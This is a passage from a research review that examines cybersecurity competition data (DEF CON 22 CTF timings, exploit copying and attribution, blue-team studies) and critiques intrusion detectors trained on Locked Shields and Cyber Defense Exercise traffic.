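Timing alone can be misleading. Four teams first scored on imap in round 113, exactly three rounds after raon_ASRT, which looks like the same pattern, but only shellphish had raon_ASRT's variant. PPP, blue-lotus and StratumAuhuur had the variant HITCON had used since round 93.

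Copying an attack could also be slow. PPP needed about half an hour to exploit justify after its release, and StratumAuhuur needed more than an hour and a half to reproduce the attack. Teams worked to copy attacks faster. In *DEF CON 21~23 CTF*, the blue-lotus player MaskRay describes building a search engine for captured traffic with two other people.

Later organizers tried to make copying less important. Order of the Overflow (2020) says that in its first two years running the contest, it often withheld the captures for a service until the service was about to be retired, because the old arrangement favored automated replay. First-score times from those years should better measure how fast teams find flaws themselves.

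### When does the clock start?

Yam counts every first-score time from round 1, but the organizers opened some services later. The clearest case is justify, which they released on the second day. PPP first scored on it in round 155, and if that was half an hour after the release, the service opened at about round 149. On that assumption, PPP took about six rounds instead of 155, and HITCON took 13 instead of 162. The median falls from 222 rounds to about 73, or from over 18 hours of play to about six hours.

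Opening times for the other services are harder to find. The published diagram of the scoring database shows whether a service was enabled, but not when it was enabled. The first round in which the system generated a flag for a service, or checked that it was up, would probably be an adequate substitute. For a later contest, Order of the Overflow's *DC CTF 2019 Finals* (2019) provides a database that includes events and announcements, which may give the opening times directly.

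The round count also leaves out the nights. The 272 rounds add up to 22 hours and 40 minutes, spread over three days, and players can keep looking for flaws after the game network closes. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) describes this arrangement at a more recent final. HITCON first scored on imap in round 93, and the next team scored 17 rounds later, after 85 minutes of play. A whole night may also have passed between the two scores, because Yam places rounds 91 and 92 near the end of the first day.

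A slow time doesn't always mean that a team lacked skill. StratumAuhuur had no decompiler for the type of processor used in the contest, and another team bought a decompiler during play. A decompiler turns machine code into something closer to readable source code. Teams that finished an exploit late also had fewer opponents to break into, because some had already repaired the flaw.

### What to do with teams that never scored

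Yam entered a failure as round 273, one more than the number of rounds, and then averaged each team's five times. For HITCON the calculation is

(32 + 54 + 273 + 162 + 93) / 5 = 122.8 rounds.

The 273 is for badger, a service that almost nobody exploited. Without it, the average for HITCON, the fastest team, drops by 37 rounds to 85.25.

Yam's badger times also wrongly place Routards first, ahead of PPP. Routards scored in the last round, so it appears one round ahead of everyone else. PPP had a working exploit before the end of the second day, but a programming error in the scoring system made it impossible for the team to score on badger. Legitimate Business Syndicate apologized to PPP for the error.

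Even without badger, 12 of the 80 times for the other services are failures. Entering them as 273 rounds is wrong, because a team that hadn't scored by the end might have needed 280 rounds or 2,000. Leaving them out is worse, because the average would then cover only the teams that succeeded. Statisticians call these censored observations, meaning that the event had not happened when the recording stopped, so only a lower bound on its time is known.

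Survival analysis is a set of methods for data of this kind. It is best known for its use in medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) explains that each case has either an event time or a censoring time, not both. *Too much information* (2022) applies the methods to a similar problem, in which programs try to solve logic puzzles and researchers stop some of the programs before they finish. *Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (2023) applies them to network data.

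The standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the survival function, which here is the share of teams that have not yet scored after round t:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all scoring rounds tᵢ up to t.

In this formula, dᵢ is the number of teams that first score in round tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that had not scored before that round and were still being observed. On imap, all 20 teams start without a score. HITCON scores in round 93, so the estimate becomes 19/20, or 0.95. After raon_ASRT scores in round 110, it is 0.95 × 18/19 = 0.90. Four of the remaining 18 teams score in round 113, which makes it 0.90 × 14/18 = 0.70. After the last first score, in round 195, it stays at 0.35 until the end. The seven teams that never scored are counted in every nᵢ, and they don't need an invented first-score time.

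Because the recording stopped for all 20 teams at once, the estimate is the fraction of teams still without a score. The method becomes more useful when observation ends at different times, for example when organizers retire a service early or when a researcher pools contests of different lengths. For a single service, the median is a good, simple alternative. The median for imap is 133.5 whether a failure counts as 273 or 10,000, while the mean depends heavily on that choice.

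Neither approach accounts for copying. The usual margins of error are valid only if one team's time doesn't depend on another's. If eight teams copied the same exploit from PPP's traffic, their eight times are closer to one observation than to eight.

### Speed and final rank

Yam found a correlation of 0.72 between a team's average time and its final rank, so slower teams tended to finish lower. Nearly every team has the same value for badger, so leaving it out barely changes the correlation. The small sample is a more serious problem, because with 20 teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.88, even assuming the teams are independent.

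A good part of the correlation also comes from whether teams scored at all, rather than how fast they did. In Yam's tables, the number of services other than badger on which a team never scored alone has a correlation of 0.53 with rank. Among the 19 teams that scored on eliza, the correlation between first-score round and rank is only 0.24, which could easily be chance in a group of this size. There are also clear exceptions, as Dragon Sector finished third even though it never scored on justify, and raon_ASRT finished seventh despite having the third-best average.

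Some correlation was inevitable, because early exploits earned more points. In each round, a team whose service was broken into lost up to 19 points for that service, and the teams that broke in divided them. A lone attacker took all 19, but five attackers got three each, after rounding down. The correlation therefore partly reflects this contest's scoring rules and is weak evidence that speed indicates skill in general. Yam warns that the metrics do not establish causes and that one event is too few for firm conclusions.

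### Copying and attribution at DEF CON 21

A second group of researchers came across copying while studying whether software can tell who launched an attack. Investigators of real break-ins rarely know who was responsible, so they can't easily test their methods. In a competition, the sender's address shows which team an attack came from.

In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (2015), Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues used the traffic from DEF CON 21, held in 2013. They reassembled the packets into streams and kept those on the ports of the contest's services, which gave them about 10 million attack records from 20 teams. Each record included the time, the sending team, the target, a hash of the content, and counts of each byte value and processor instruction. For each target, they trained a classifier on the earliest 90% of the attacks and tested it on the latest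 10%.

Random guessing among the 19 possible attackers would be right about 5% of the time. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right 37% of the time on average, ranging from 22% to 50% for individual targets.

Copied exploits caused most of the errors. When three teams send identical bytes to the same victim, the counts are also identical, so the classifier has little basis for choosing among the teams. Nunes and colleagues call an attack "deceptive" if several teams used the same payload against the same target. Just under 35% of the distinct attacks met this definition, and repeated uses of them by the copying teams made up almost 90% of all attacks. The term "deceptive" is misleading, since a team that reuses an exploit probably wants the points and doesn't care whom investigators blame. Some matches may not be copies, because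 two teams can independently send the same short, ordinary request.

The researchers then removed some of the copies from the training data. Keeping only the three most frequent users of each payload raised the accuracy to 42%. Keeping only the first team to use it lowered the accuracy to 34%, because by the last tenth of the contest, the team using an exploit was often not the one that had introduced it.

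*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution*, a follow-up on the same data, reached 62% accuracy. It first applies logical rules to shorten the list of suspects, for example by ruling out the first user of a payload that other teams have since adopted. The classifier then chooses from the list. In the simplest version, the rules cut the list from 19 teams to about six on average, but the real attacker was still on it in only 66% of cases. The final version raised that share to 78%, partly by using the time each team typically took to copy an exploit. These times varied widely, so the rules group teams by speed, such as those that took under 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) and those that took more than 8,000. According to the paper, most teams captured and repackaged exploits that had worked for others.

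These accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method would work in a real investigation. The classifier was trained on 90% of the attacks on each target and only has to choose among 20 known teams, while an investigator may be facing someone new. Almost 20% of the test cases had payloads that did not appear in the training data, and the simplest version of the rules got more than 80% of those cases wrong.

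The figure of 10 million attacks is also uncertain, because the researchers inspected only some of the streams by hand. For DEF CON 22, Yam counted about 506,000 exploit runs that returned a flag the attackers later redeemed. The two contests are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that many of the 2013 records are failed attempts or harmless traffic.

Even the sender's address may be unreliable. Jeffxx reports that in 2014, PPP had built software for attacking through weaker teams' servers. If anyone did the same in 2013, some records list the wrong team as the attacker, and a classifier that identified the real attacker would be marked wrong.

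### Timing in other competitions

Studies of timing in other competitions seem to be rare. Andersson, Granåsen and colleagues (2011), in *Exploratory Sequential Data Analysis of a Cyber Defence Exercise*, reconstructed attacks and countermeasures from Baltic Cyber Shield 2010, a multinational defense exercise, and analyzed them as sequences. Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, analyzed computers rather than teams. They combined the severity scores of each computer's flaws into a single score in different ways, and tested these combined scores against real attacks.

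*Metrics Towards Measuring Cyber Agility* (2019) proposes general measures of how fast attackers and defenders adapt to each other, including how far one side lags behind the other. Its case study used data from a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attacks. The researchers had to leave out the lag measure because the data did not cover every stage of the attackers' development. Competition data would suit this measure better because the scoring system records thefts in every round.

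The easiest next step would be to repeat Yam's table for another DEF CON final. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2013 Visual Branding* (2013) offers the scoring database from DEF CON 21 for download. A researcher could use it to calculate first-score times for that contest, which Nunes and colleagues studied, and to check which of their 10 million records were successful thefts.

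## How do defenders respond, and how fast?

Defenders' speed is harder to measure than attackers' speed, because the scoring system records each theft but not the repair that prevents the next one. The main figures come from Yam's study of DEF CON 22. Services of the five highest-ranked teams stopped losing flags after about 205 rounds on average, or 17 hours of play. For the five lowest-ranked teams, the average was about 262 rounds, close to the end of the contest. But these figures only show when the last theft from each service occurred, and some teams had probably repaired flaws hours earlier.

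### Traces of a defense

Game-state data shows when a service stops losing flags and when it goes down. A researcher can search the packets for an exploit that works in one round and fails in the next. System logs can show the defenders' change itself. A researcher could use the Linux logs from the Czech exercise to measure the delay between a hostile connection and the firewall change that followed it, but Tovarňák and colleagues do not report this measurement.

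The Czech attackers could also switch to a new address whenever a blue team blocked the old one. A sudden change of address in the flows may therefore mean a team had just blocked the previous address, although attackers could switch for other reasons too.

Some of these changes are preparation rather than response. The Czech teams had a whole day to secure their networks before the contest. In the 2017 Cyber Defense Exercise, according to *CDX*, officials began scoring availability the day before the attacks started. Closing an account before the attacks start is not evidence of how a team reacts to a break-in.

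None of these records shows when the defenders noticed an attack. Suppose Heron steals a flag from Otter's shop at 14:03. An Otter player spots the flag in the team's outgoing traffic at 14:20, finds the programming error at 14:45 and installs a corrected version of the shop at 15:00. The recording contains the theft and a failed attempt soon after 15:00. It would look the same if the player had never noticed the theft and had found the error by reading the program.

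Incident reports are the closest thing to a record of defenders noticing an attack. The NCCDC rules ask for a timeline of the attacker's activity in each report. Teams must leave their reports behind after the contest, so the organizers could release them with the traffic. But a vague or incomplete report earns no credit, so teams have little reason to report a break-in they only partly understand.

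*Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* (Maennel, 2017) proposes recording five timestamps for each incident a team handles and comparing the intervals between them. Maennel tried this at Locked Shields 2017 with qualitative methods, and suggests that packet captures could provide the times without disturbing the players. Captures alone would probably not provide all five, because a team can notice an attack without producing any traffic.

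### Patch times at DEF CON 22

Yam counted a service as patched from the first round after it last lost a flag. The table gives these rounds for the top five teams, the bottom five and binja, whose case shows a problem with the measure. "To the end" means the service lost a flag in the final round.

| Team | Rank | eliza | wdub | justify | imap | Yam's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 1 | 250 | To the end | 237 | 112 | 218 |
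| HITCON | 2 | 132 | To the end | 224 | 159 | 197 |
| Dragon Sector | 3 | 220 | To the end | 193 | 113 | 200 |
| Reckless Abandon | 4 | 228 | 268 | To the end | 119 | 222 |
| blue-lotus | 5 | 174 | 270 | 196 | 113 | 188 |
| binja | 13 | 259 | No thefts | No thefts | No thefts | 270 |
| penthackon | 16 | To the end | To the end | To the end | 254 | 268 |
| BalalaikaCr3w | 17 | 261 | To the end | To the end | No thefts | 270 |
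| Gallopsled | 18 | To the end | To the end | To the end | No thefts | 273 |
| shellphish | 19 | 245 | To the end | 221 | 206 | 236 |
| HackingForChiMac | 20 | 272 | To the end | 242 | To the end | 265 |

More than half of the gap between the top and bottom five comes from imap, the e-mail service. HITCON first stole an imap flag in round 93, and raon_ASRT in round 110. PPP lost its last imap flag in round 111, and Dragon Sector and blue-lotus lost theirs in round 112. These teams may have been reacting to raon_ASRT, which sent almost all its stolen flags in readable form, rather than to HITCON, whose thefts were harder to spot. If so, they fixed the vulnerability within about 15 minutes of play. They could also have worked on the fix overnight, since the first day ended at about the time of HITCON's first theft.

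PPP and blue-lotus began stealing imap flags in round 113, so they seem to have repaired their own servers and attacked everyone else's at almost the same time. More Smoked Leet Chicken secured its mail server as early as PPP did but never stole an imap flag, so a team could defend a service well without being able to attack it.

On other services, teams kept losing flags long after they knew how to steal them. HITCON was still losing flags from its mail server 65 rounds after it first attacked the service. PPP first exploited eliza in round 51 and lost its last eliza flag in round 249, more than 16 hours of play later. A team that can exploit a flaw usually knows enough to fix it, so slow repair probably doesn't explain a delay that long.

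### Does the last theft date the repair?

The measured repair time can be far later than the actual one. Each service had more than one flaw, so a team that fixed one could still lose flags through another. Attackers also left back doors, such as the program raon_ASRT planted, which would have kept sending out each new eliza flag after the victim fixed eliza. PPP's two-part attack could make wdub look unrepaired when the opening was in justify.

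The results for wdub, the web server, are the least believable. By Yam's last-theft rule, nobody patched it before round 268, and 17 of the 20 teams, including PPP, never did. But Yam also found that HackingForChiMac, which used one version of its wdub exploit for most of the contest, stopped getting flags from some teams after round 89. PPP had moved on to newer versions and could still steal flags from those teams. The simplest explanation is that some teams had fixed the original flaw by about round 89, roughly two hours after eight teams started using it at the same time, and that the rule missed all of those repairs.

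It also doesn't account for how often a team lost flags. PPP lost 360 in all, under 2% of the 20,672 that its 19 rivals could have taken from four services over 272 rounds. A service counts as unpatched if a rival stole even one flag from it in the last round, even if every attempt in the preceding hours had failed.

The treatment of services that never lost a flag affects the conclusions more. There were six: three of binja's, and the mail servers of StratumAuhuur, BalalaikaCr3w and Gallopsled. Yam could not tell whether the teams had patched them, so he entered round 273 for each, the same value he gave services that rivals kept stealing flags from until the end. As a result, binja ranks as the third-slowest patcher even though it lost only 16 flags.

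Taken literally, Yam's rule would give the opposite result, because a service that never loses a flag would count as patched from round 1. binja's average patch time would then fall from 269.5 to 65.5, the fastest of all, and the correlation between patch time and final rank would drop from Yam's 0.72 to 0.17. The most defensible choice is to leave out the six services that never lost a flag, since they have no last theft from which to date a patch. The correlation is then 0.73, almost the same as Yam's.

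Three of binja's services lost nothing, probably because the team defended them well or blocked its rivals in a way that sometimes also blocked the organizers' checks. Downtime explains at most part of this record. binja's services failed the checks 272 times, the most of any team, and nobody can steal from a service that is down. But even if all the failures fell on those three services, they were still up for two thirds of the contest.

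A better measure would track each pair of attacking and defending teams. If HITCON steals flags from PPP's eliza in every round up to 180 and none afterwards, but keeps stealing from other teams with the same exploit, PPP probably fixed that flaw in about round 181. Yam suggests a similar search of the packets. The game-state data would be enough for a first attempt.

### Why keep a vulnerable service running?

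Yam also measured uptime, the share of checks that a team's services passed. It ranged from 80% for binja to 95% for HITCON. PPP won the competition with the tenth-best uptime, 89%.

| Measure | Correlation with final rank |
|---|---|
| Flags stolen | −0.73 |
| Patch time | 0.72 |
| Uptime | −0.71 |
| Flags lost | 0.36 |

Rank 1 is the best, so the negative correlation for uptime means that teams with more uptime tended to finish higher. Yam concludes that patching mattered less than keeping services up, and that a purely offensive strategy may have worked better than a balanced one. The evidence is thin, with only 20 teams. The 95% confidence interval is −0.88 to −0.38 for uptime and −0.10 to 0.69 for flags lost, so the two correlations could be equally strong. Patch time, another measure of defense, has about the same correlation with rank as flags stolen.

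The count of flags lost is also a poor measure of damage. If ten rivals steal from a service in the same round, the count rises by ten, but the victim loses 19 points, the same as if only one rival had stolen from it. The number of rounds in which a service lost at least one flag would be a better measure.

The scoring rules explain much of the teams' behavior. A team lost 19 points each round for a service that was down. If a vulnerable service stayed up, the team lost at most 19 points, and nothing if no one attacked it successfully, so switching it off saved no points. Installing a patch risked the same loss because, as the organizer US Cyber Games warns its own players, a patch can accidentally break the service. The main reason to switch a service off was to deny points to a particular rival. If only one team attacked a service successfully, that team took all 19 points, whereas the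 points lost for a service that was down were split among all the teams whose copy was up, usually about one point each.

Many teams also had little left to protect. Each team began with 417 points on each service, and its score on a service could not fall below zero. A team that lost 19 points every round would reach zero in 22 rounds, or less than two hours, unless it earned more points by attacking the same service on other teams. The teams ranked 14th to 19th finished with between 899 and 997 points. They had started with a total of 834 points on badger and a sixth service that the organizers never switched on, so they had probably lost nearly everything on the other four. Patching a service with no points left would have gained them almost nothing. Successful attackers had points to protect and so had more reason to patch, which could produce much of the correlation between patch time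 and rank even if all the teams were equally skilled at patching.

The game-state data also doesn't show why a service failed a check. Its owner may have broken it or been replacing it, or a rival may have crashed it.

DEF CON patch times are a bad guide to how fast defenders respond at a company. A company has far more reason than a player to shut down a server that is leaking data, because the theft of customer records can't be undone, whereas a stolen flag is worthless after five minutes. The players also had a live display, which companies lack, that showed every successful attack as a projectile flying from the attacker to the victim.

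Collegiate contests put similar pressure on teams to stay online. NCCDC teams lose points for downtime and for using the organizers' recovery services. The rules also forbid tools that deliberately break normal functions, for example by cutting every outgoing connection after 30 seconds. A student who leaves a compromised server running may be responding to these penalties and rules.

### Studies of blue teams

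Few researchers have used competition data to study how defenders behave, and those who have mostly measured teamwork rather than speed. *Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work* (2011) describes a trial of data collection at the Pacific Rim collegiate contest and proposes that defenders who better understand what is happening on their network perform better.

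*Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (2018) covers eight teams of eight students at the 2017 Mid-Atlantic contest. An observer sat with each team and rated its teamwork on 13 statements, and the players reported their experience and the roles they could fill. The researchers tested whether communication, years of experience and number of roles predicted the official scores.

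Teams that covered more roles kept their services running better, with an estimated effect of 1.03 and a 95% interval from −0.15 to 1.94. More experienced teams scored higher on incident reports (1.22, from −0.45 to 2.91). Both intervals include zero, which is unsurprising with eight teams and three predictors. None of the three predictors had a clear effect of its own on the red-team score, which most directly reflects how well a team stopped intruders.

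The paper also groups teams by skill as novice, proficient or expert, and describes the expert teams as the best performers. But it numbers the teams from lowest total score to highest, and one of the three expert teams is team 2, which would make its score the second lowest.

Players at the 2016 contest wore badges that detected face-to-face contact. Teams with less contact scored higher on services and incident reports, perhaps because their members already knew their jobs. *Team Performance in a Series of Regional and National US Cybersecurity Defense* extends this work to the national finals. None of these studies measured how quickly teams responded to attacks, although packet captures exist from the Mid-Atlantic contests and the national finals.

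*Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), the most recent study of Locked Shields, compares what blue team members from the 2024 exercise said in interviews with the official scores. Successful teams automated much of their work and had a clear internal structure. But the study relied on interviews rather than a record of what the teams did, and members of the same team gave identical ratings of their preparedness, so several interviews with one team may amount to a single opinion. Tammsoo notes that systematic research on blue-team tactics in such exercises is lacking.

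Locked Shields may already produce the data for a better study. According to Tammsoo, the organizers use event logs to check whether automated red-team attacks on the blue teams' services have succeeded. If they repeat the same attack throughout the exercise, the log would show when it stopped working against each team. That would be a much better estimate of when a team made its repair than the time of the last theft. Researchers could also use the log to check whether automated defenders are faster. Participants writing for the software company Dynatrace say that a joint AI research team has played in the partners' run.

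## Can the recordings train and test intrusion detectors?

Detectors trained on competition traffic can score almost perfectly on other traffic from the same event, but the best test so far suggests that they do badly on a new network. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Leoste, 2025) reports results for two detectors trained on data from the 2023 Locked Shields exercise. Both caught more than 99% of the hostile flows from that year's event. On the 2024 data from the same exercise, one caught 12% and the other 35%, and most of their alerts were false.

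### The simulated data that came first

Competitions attracted researchers because the standard test data were simulated. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced labelled recordings for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The data came from an emulated government site where software imitated hundreds of users.

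Some of the attacks could be detected from an artifact of the simulation. Every packet carries a time-to-live value, which each router lowers by one so that stray packets don't circulate forever. Sangster and colleagues describe a trivial detector, by the researchers Mahoney and Chan, based on the observation that every hostile packet had a value of 126 or 253. Computers commonly start the count at 128 or 255, so these values probably mean only that the attacking machines were two routers away.

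*On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2018) reports a smaller effect, with the field exposing 33 attacks, still roughly a sixth of the total. A detector could use that field to catch them without recognizing anything the attackers did. It would then fail on any network where attackers were three routers away.

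KDD 99, a popular dataset derived from the 1998 recording, also consisted mostly of duplicates, which made up more than 75% of its records. The attacks in all these datasets became outdated as well. Competitions seemed a good source of replacement data because they have live attackers and new software every year.

### The 2009 Cyber Defense Exercise

Sangster and colleagues tested the idea at the Cyber Defense Exercise of April 21–24, 2009. West Point and seven other military colleges each built a network with a website, e-mail, chat and other services. Each network also had to include three workstations that the organizers supplied and that the teams were told not to trust. About 30 NSA attackers, with a pool of more than 65,000 addresses, could attack from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. each day.

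The researchers recorded at three points and proposed to label traffic according to where it appeared.

| Sensor | Position | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A | The red team's link to the exercise | All traffic that the red team initiated |
| B | Just inside West Point's outer router | All incoming traffic, and outgoing traffic that West Point's filters let through |
| C | The main switch inside West Point's network | Incoming traffic that the filters let through, and all outgoing traffic |

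If an incoming packet appears at sensor B but not at sensor C, West Point's filters probably blocked it. Sensor C received the same traffic as West Point's own intrusion detector, so a researcher could run a new detector on the recording and compare its alerts with the ones the defenders had.

A "red" label on traffic at sensor A means only that the attackers, the red team, sent it, not that it was part of an attack. Traffic there came mostly from the red team, which also ran a program that sent harmless e-mail and web requests over the same link to hide its attacks. A detector that correctly ignores one of these requests would be marked down for missing an attack, and a detector trained on the labels could learn that ordinary e-mail is hostile.

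Sangster and colleagues suggest that researchers could treat the attacks and the cover traffic as a single thing to detect. This might work for the 2009 recording, but the detector could learn to recognize the NSA's traffic program, which other attackers don't use. The command logs they also asked for would be a better basis for labels.

In the meantime, researchers can use the alerts from West Point's detector and e-mails in which the team captain reported suspected attacks and their source addresses to the judges. Both help find attacks that the defenders noticed, but researchers also need to know about the ones they missed.

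Later surveys disagree about whether the 2009 recording counts as labelled data. Ring and colleagues list it as unlabelled because nobody marked the individual packets, while Cordero and colleagues list it as having labelled attacks and ground truth. For testing a detector packet by packet, it is safer to treat the recording as unlabelled.

The recording also contains few successful attacks for its size. The red team scanned West Point's network almost constantly and flooded it with connection requests for 15 minutes, but West Point's team suffered no major compromise. Some machines in the exercise did carry rootkits (hidden programs that keep an attacker in control) that the NSA had written for the event. But much of the hostile traffic was scanning, which detectors could already recognize in 2009.

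### How the Locked Shields data were labelled

Traffic in the Locked Shields recordings was labelled by address instead of by sensor. For the 2023 partners' run, researchers set up an extra virtual blue team and recorded its network over the two days of the exercise. They marked a flow as malicious if either end was a known red-team address, and 10% of the flows met this condition.

Melella credits the labels to good documentation of the attackers' actions, but this rule needs only a list of the attackers' addresses. It can be wrong in two ways:

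- **Attacks labelled as harmless.** If an attacker takes over a blue-team computer and uses it to attack the machine next to it, both ends of the connection have blue-team addresses. The 2023 data label this traffic as benign, although it is one of the most important things for a defender to catch.
- **Harmless traffic labelled as an attack.** If a red-team member simply opens a page on a blue team's website, the flow is malicious under the rule. This is the same problem as in 2009.

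Dijk and colleagues improved the 2024 data's labels for traffic inside the network. According to Leoste, about 520,000 of the 2024 flows, or 2.6%, are malicious.

A third label would help with the flows that remain uncertain. Ring and colleagues describe CTU-13, a recording of infected computers on a university network. Its creators labelled traffic from infected machines as hostile, traffic that matched certain filters as normal, and everything else as "background," which could be either. Competition organizers could use the "background" label for cover traffic and for connections from machines that the red team may have taken over. Researchers could then leave these flows out when they score a detector.

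Each flow in the 2023 release has 101 fields, including any alerts from the detector Suricata. A separate list gives the goal, method, tools, target and time of each of the red team's main attacks, with identifiers that link the attacks to their flows. The data also have a few smaller faults. For example, 6,688 flows have protocol codes that Leoste could not find in the documentation.

### Near-perfect scores that did not last a year

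Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with three numbers. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if both are high. A detector with 100% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of just 18%.

Melella took a classifier that other researchers had developed on a private Locked Shields recording and tested it on the 2023 data. It reached an F1 of 0.997, compared with 0.984 on the private data. This is good evidence that the method works on more than one Locked Shields recording. But Melella was repeating the earlier experiment on new data, and so probably retrained the classifier. The result therefore doesn't show that a detector trained at one event would work at another.

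Leoste trained a random forest and a small neural network on the 2023 flows, then tested both on the 2024 data without retraining. He left out the addresses so that the detectors couldn't memorize the red team's machines.

| Detector | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2023 | 99.996% | 99.52% | 99.76% |
| Neural network | 2023 | 99.91% | 99.82% | 99.87% |
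| Random forest | 2024 | 38.86% | 12.06% | 18.41% |
| Neural network | 2024 | 12.47% | 35.23% | 18.42% |

These figures are for versions that used the time between packets. Leoste also tried leaving the timing out, since it depends on the network and might not transfer. This made the 2024 results worse. The random forest caught only 1.2% of hostile flows, and the neural network produced about 2.3 million false alarms over the 31.6-hour recording, or about 20 per second.

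Accuracy, the share of all flows that a detector classifies correctly, does not show this failure. The random forest was still 97.25% accurate on the 2024 data, but a detector that never raised an alert would have been 97.43% accurate, because that share of the flows was benign.

There are several possible reasons for the drop:

- **The exercise changed.** The organizers use a different network and new attacks each year. Leoste considers this the main reason and expected a drop. He cites a study of alerts over time in which more than half of the attack signatures in the later test data were absent from the earlier training data.
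- **Attacks were rarer.** When a smaller share of the flows is hostile, precision falls even if the detector is just as good. If 10% of the 2024 flows had been hostile, as in 2023, the neural network's F1 would have been about 36%, and the random forest's about 21%. Rarity therefore explains some of the neural network's drop but very little of the random forest's.
- **The labels changed.** The 2023 labels taught the detectors that attacks launched from a compromised machine inside the network are harmless, while the 2024 labels should count these as attacks. This could explain some of the missed attacks. It can't explain the random forest's extra false alarms, which rose from 11 to about 80,000, because relabelling benign flows as hostile can only reduce that number.
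- **Leoste prepared the data differently.** He removed 2024 flows with missing values, including almost a fifth of the hostile ones. The effect on the scores is unknown, though it seems unlikely to account for most of such a large drop.

Researchers could estimate how much the labels affect recall by rescoring the detectors on only the 2024 hostile flows that have a red-team address at one end. If recall were still close to 12% and 35%, the labels would not be the main problem.

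The near-perfect results for 2023 may also be partly due to the labelling rule. Leoste removed the addresses but kept fields that show whether each end of a flow was outside the network. If the red team's addresses were all external, the 2023 rule would never label a flow between two internal machines as malicious, so the detectors could partly infer the labels from these fields.

Suricata, which mainly compares traffic with a list of known attack patterns, had an F1 of only 53.1% on the 2023 data with its standard rules. Leoste sees this as evidence that simple pattern matching can't handle such complex attacks. But Suricata looks for signs of an attack, while the labels mark everything the red team's machines sent or received, which gave detectors trained on the labels a large advantage. Under these labels, ignoring a harmless connection from a red-team machine would be a miss, and correctly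 flagging an attack from one blue-team machine on another would be a false alarm.

These scores also count flows rather than attacks, which is a problem because one scan can create thousands of flows, while a break-in may need only one or two. Based on Leoste's percentages, the neural network missed about 580 hostile flows in a typical test on the 2023 data, and the random forest missed about 1,580. The missed flows might be unimportant pieces of scans, or they might include the most damaging break-ins. Because the 2023 release links flows to specific attacks, researchers could count how many attacks each detector missed entirely.

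Leoste's test was deliberately harsher than real use, where a security team would update its detector. He suggests training on several years of Locked Shields data, monitoring for changes in the traffic, and having a person label the flows that the detector is least sure about. The first suggestion would be easy to try once a third year of data is available, by training on two years and testing on the third.

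### Why the share of hostile traffic matters so much

A detector with the same error rates in both settings would look much better in a competition than in a company, because a much larger share of competition traffic is hostile. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness, because attacks make up so little of ordinary traffic.

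Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If half of a million events on a network are attacks, the detector raises 495,000 correct alerts and 5,000 false ones, so 99% of its alerts are correct.

Now suppose only one event in 10,000 is hostile, so the million events include 100 attacks. The same detector catches 99 of them, but it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 999,900 events, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts are correct, or about 1%, so a security analyst would have to look at about 100 alerts to find one attack.

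In general, if p is the share of events that are hostile, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events that cause a false alarm, the share of alerts that are correct is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

The table gives the result for the same detector at different levels of hostile traffic.

| Hostile share | Example | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Roughly the 2009 Cyber Defense Exercise | 99% |
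| 10% | Locked Shields, 2023 | 92% |
| 2.6% | Locked Shields, 2024 | 72% |
| 0.01% | Illustration of a quiet network | 1% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alerts to be correct at the lowest level. The value of p varies between real networks and depends on what counts as an event, since a single scan could be counted as one event or thousands.

Leoste's random forest seems to have solved this problem on the 2023 data. It raised 11 false alarms on roughly 2.9 million harmless flows, assuming he tested on a fifth of the data, as his figures imply. At that false-alarm rate, about 96% of its alerts would be correct even if only one flow in 10,000 were hostile.

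On the 2024 data, however, the false-alarm rate was about 0.5%, more than a thousand times higher, and the detector caught far fewer attacks. If one flow in 10,000 were hostile, only about one alert in 400 would be correct. The detector's high precision on the 2023 data therefore doesn't show that it would raise few false alarms on another network.

### What else is missing from the traffic

The harmless traffic in a competition is also unusual, so the measured false-alarm rate is unreliable. Most competitions run on isolated networks to protect the internet from the attacks. The 2009 exercise allowed no outside traffic, so its recording lacks the internet's constant background noise, such as old worms scanning for vulnerable machines and the side effects of flooding attacks on other networks.

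Legitimate traffic can also look strange. Sangster and colleagues cite the network researcher Vern Paxson, who found private addresses leaking onto the public internet and packets split up despite being marked "don't fragment." A detector might raise many false alarms on traffic like this, but a test on an isolated network wouldn't reveal them.

The recordings also contain little ordinary use. In 2009, about 20 organizers used the teams' websites and e-mail by hand, and scripts on three workstations in each network browsed web pages. In Locked Shields, a team plays the users, and the attackers trick some of them into opening infected files. Scoring programs also check the services repeatedly. Leoste says the scoring traffic is easy to tell apart from human use, so it probably makes the benign flows easier to classify.

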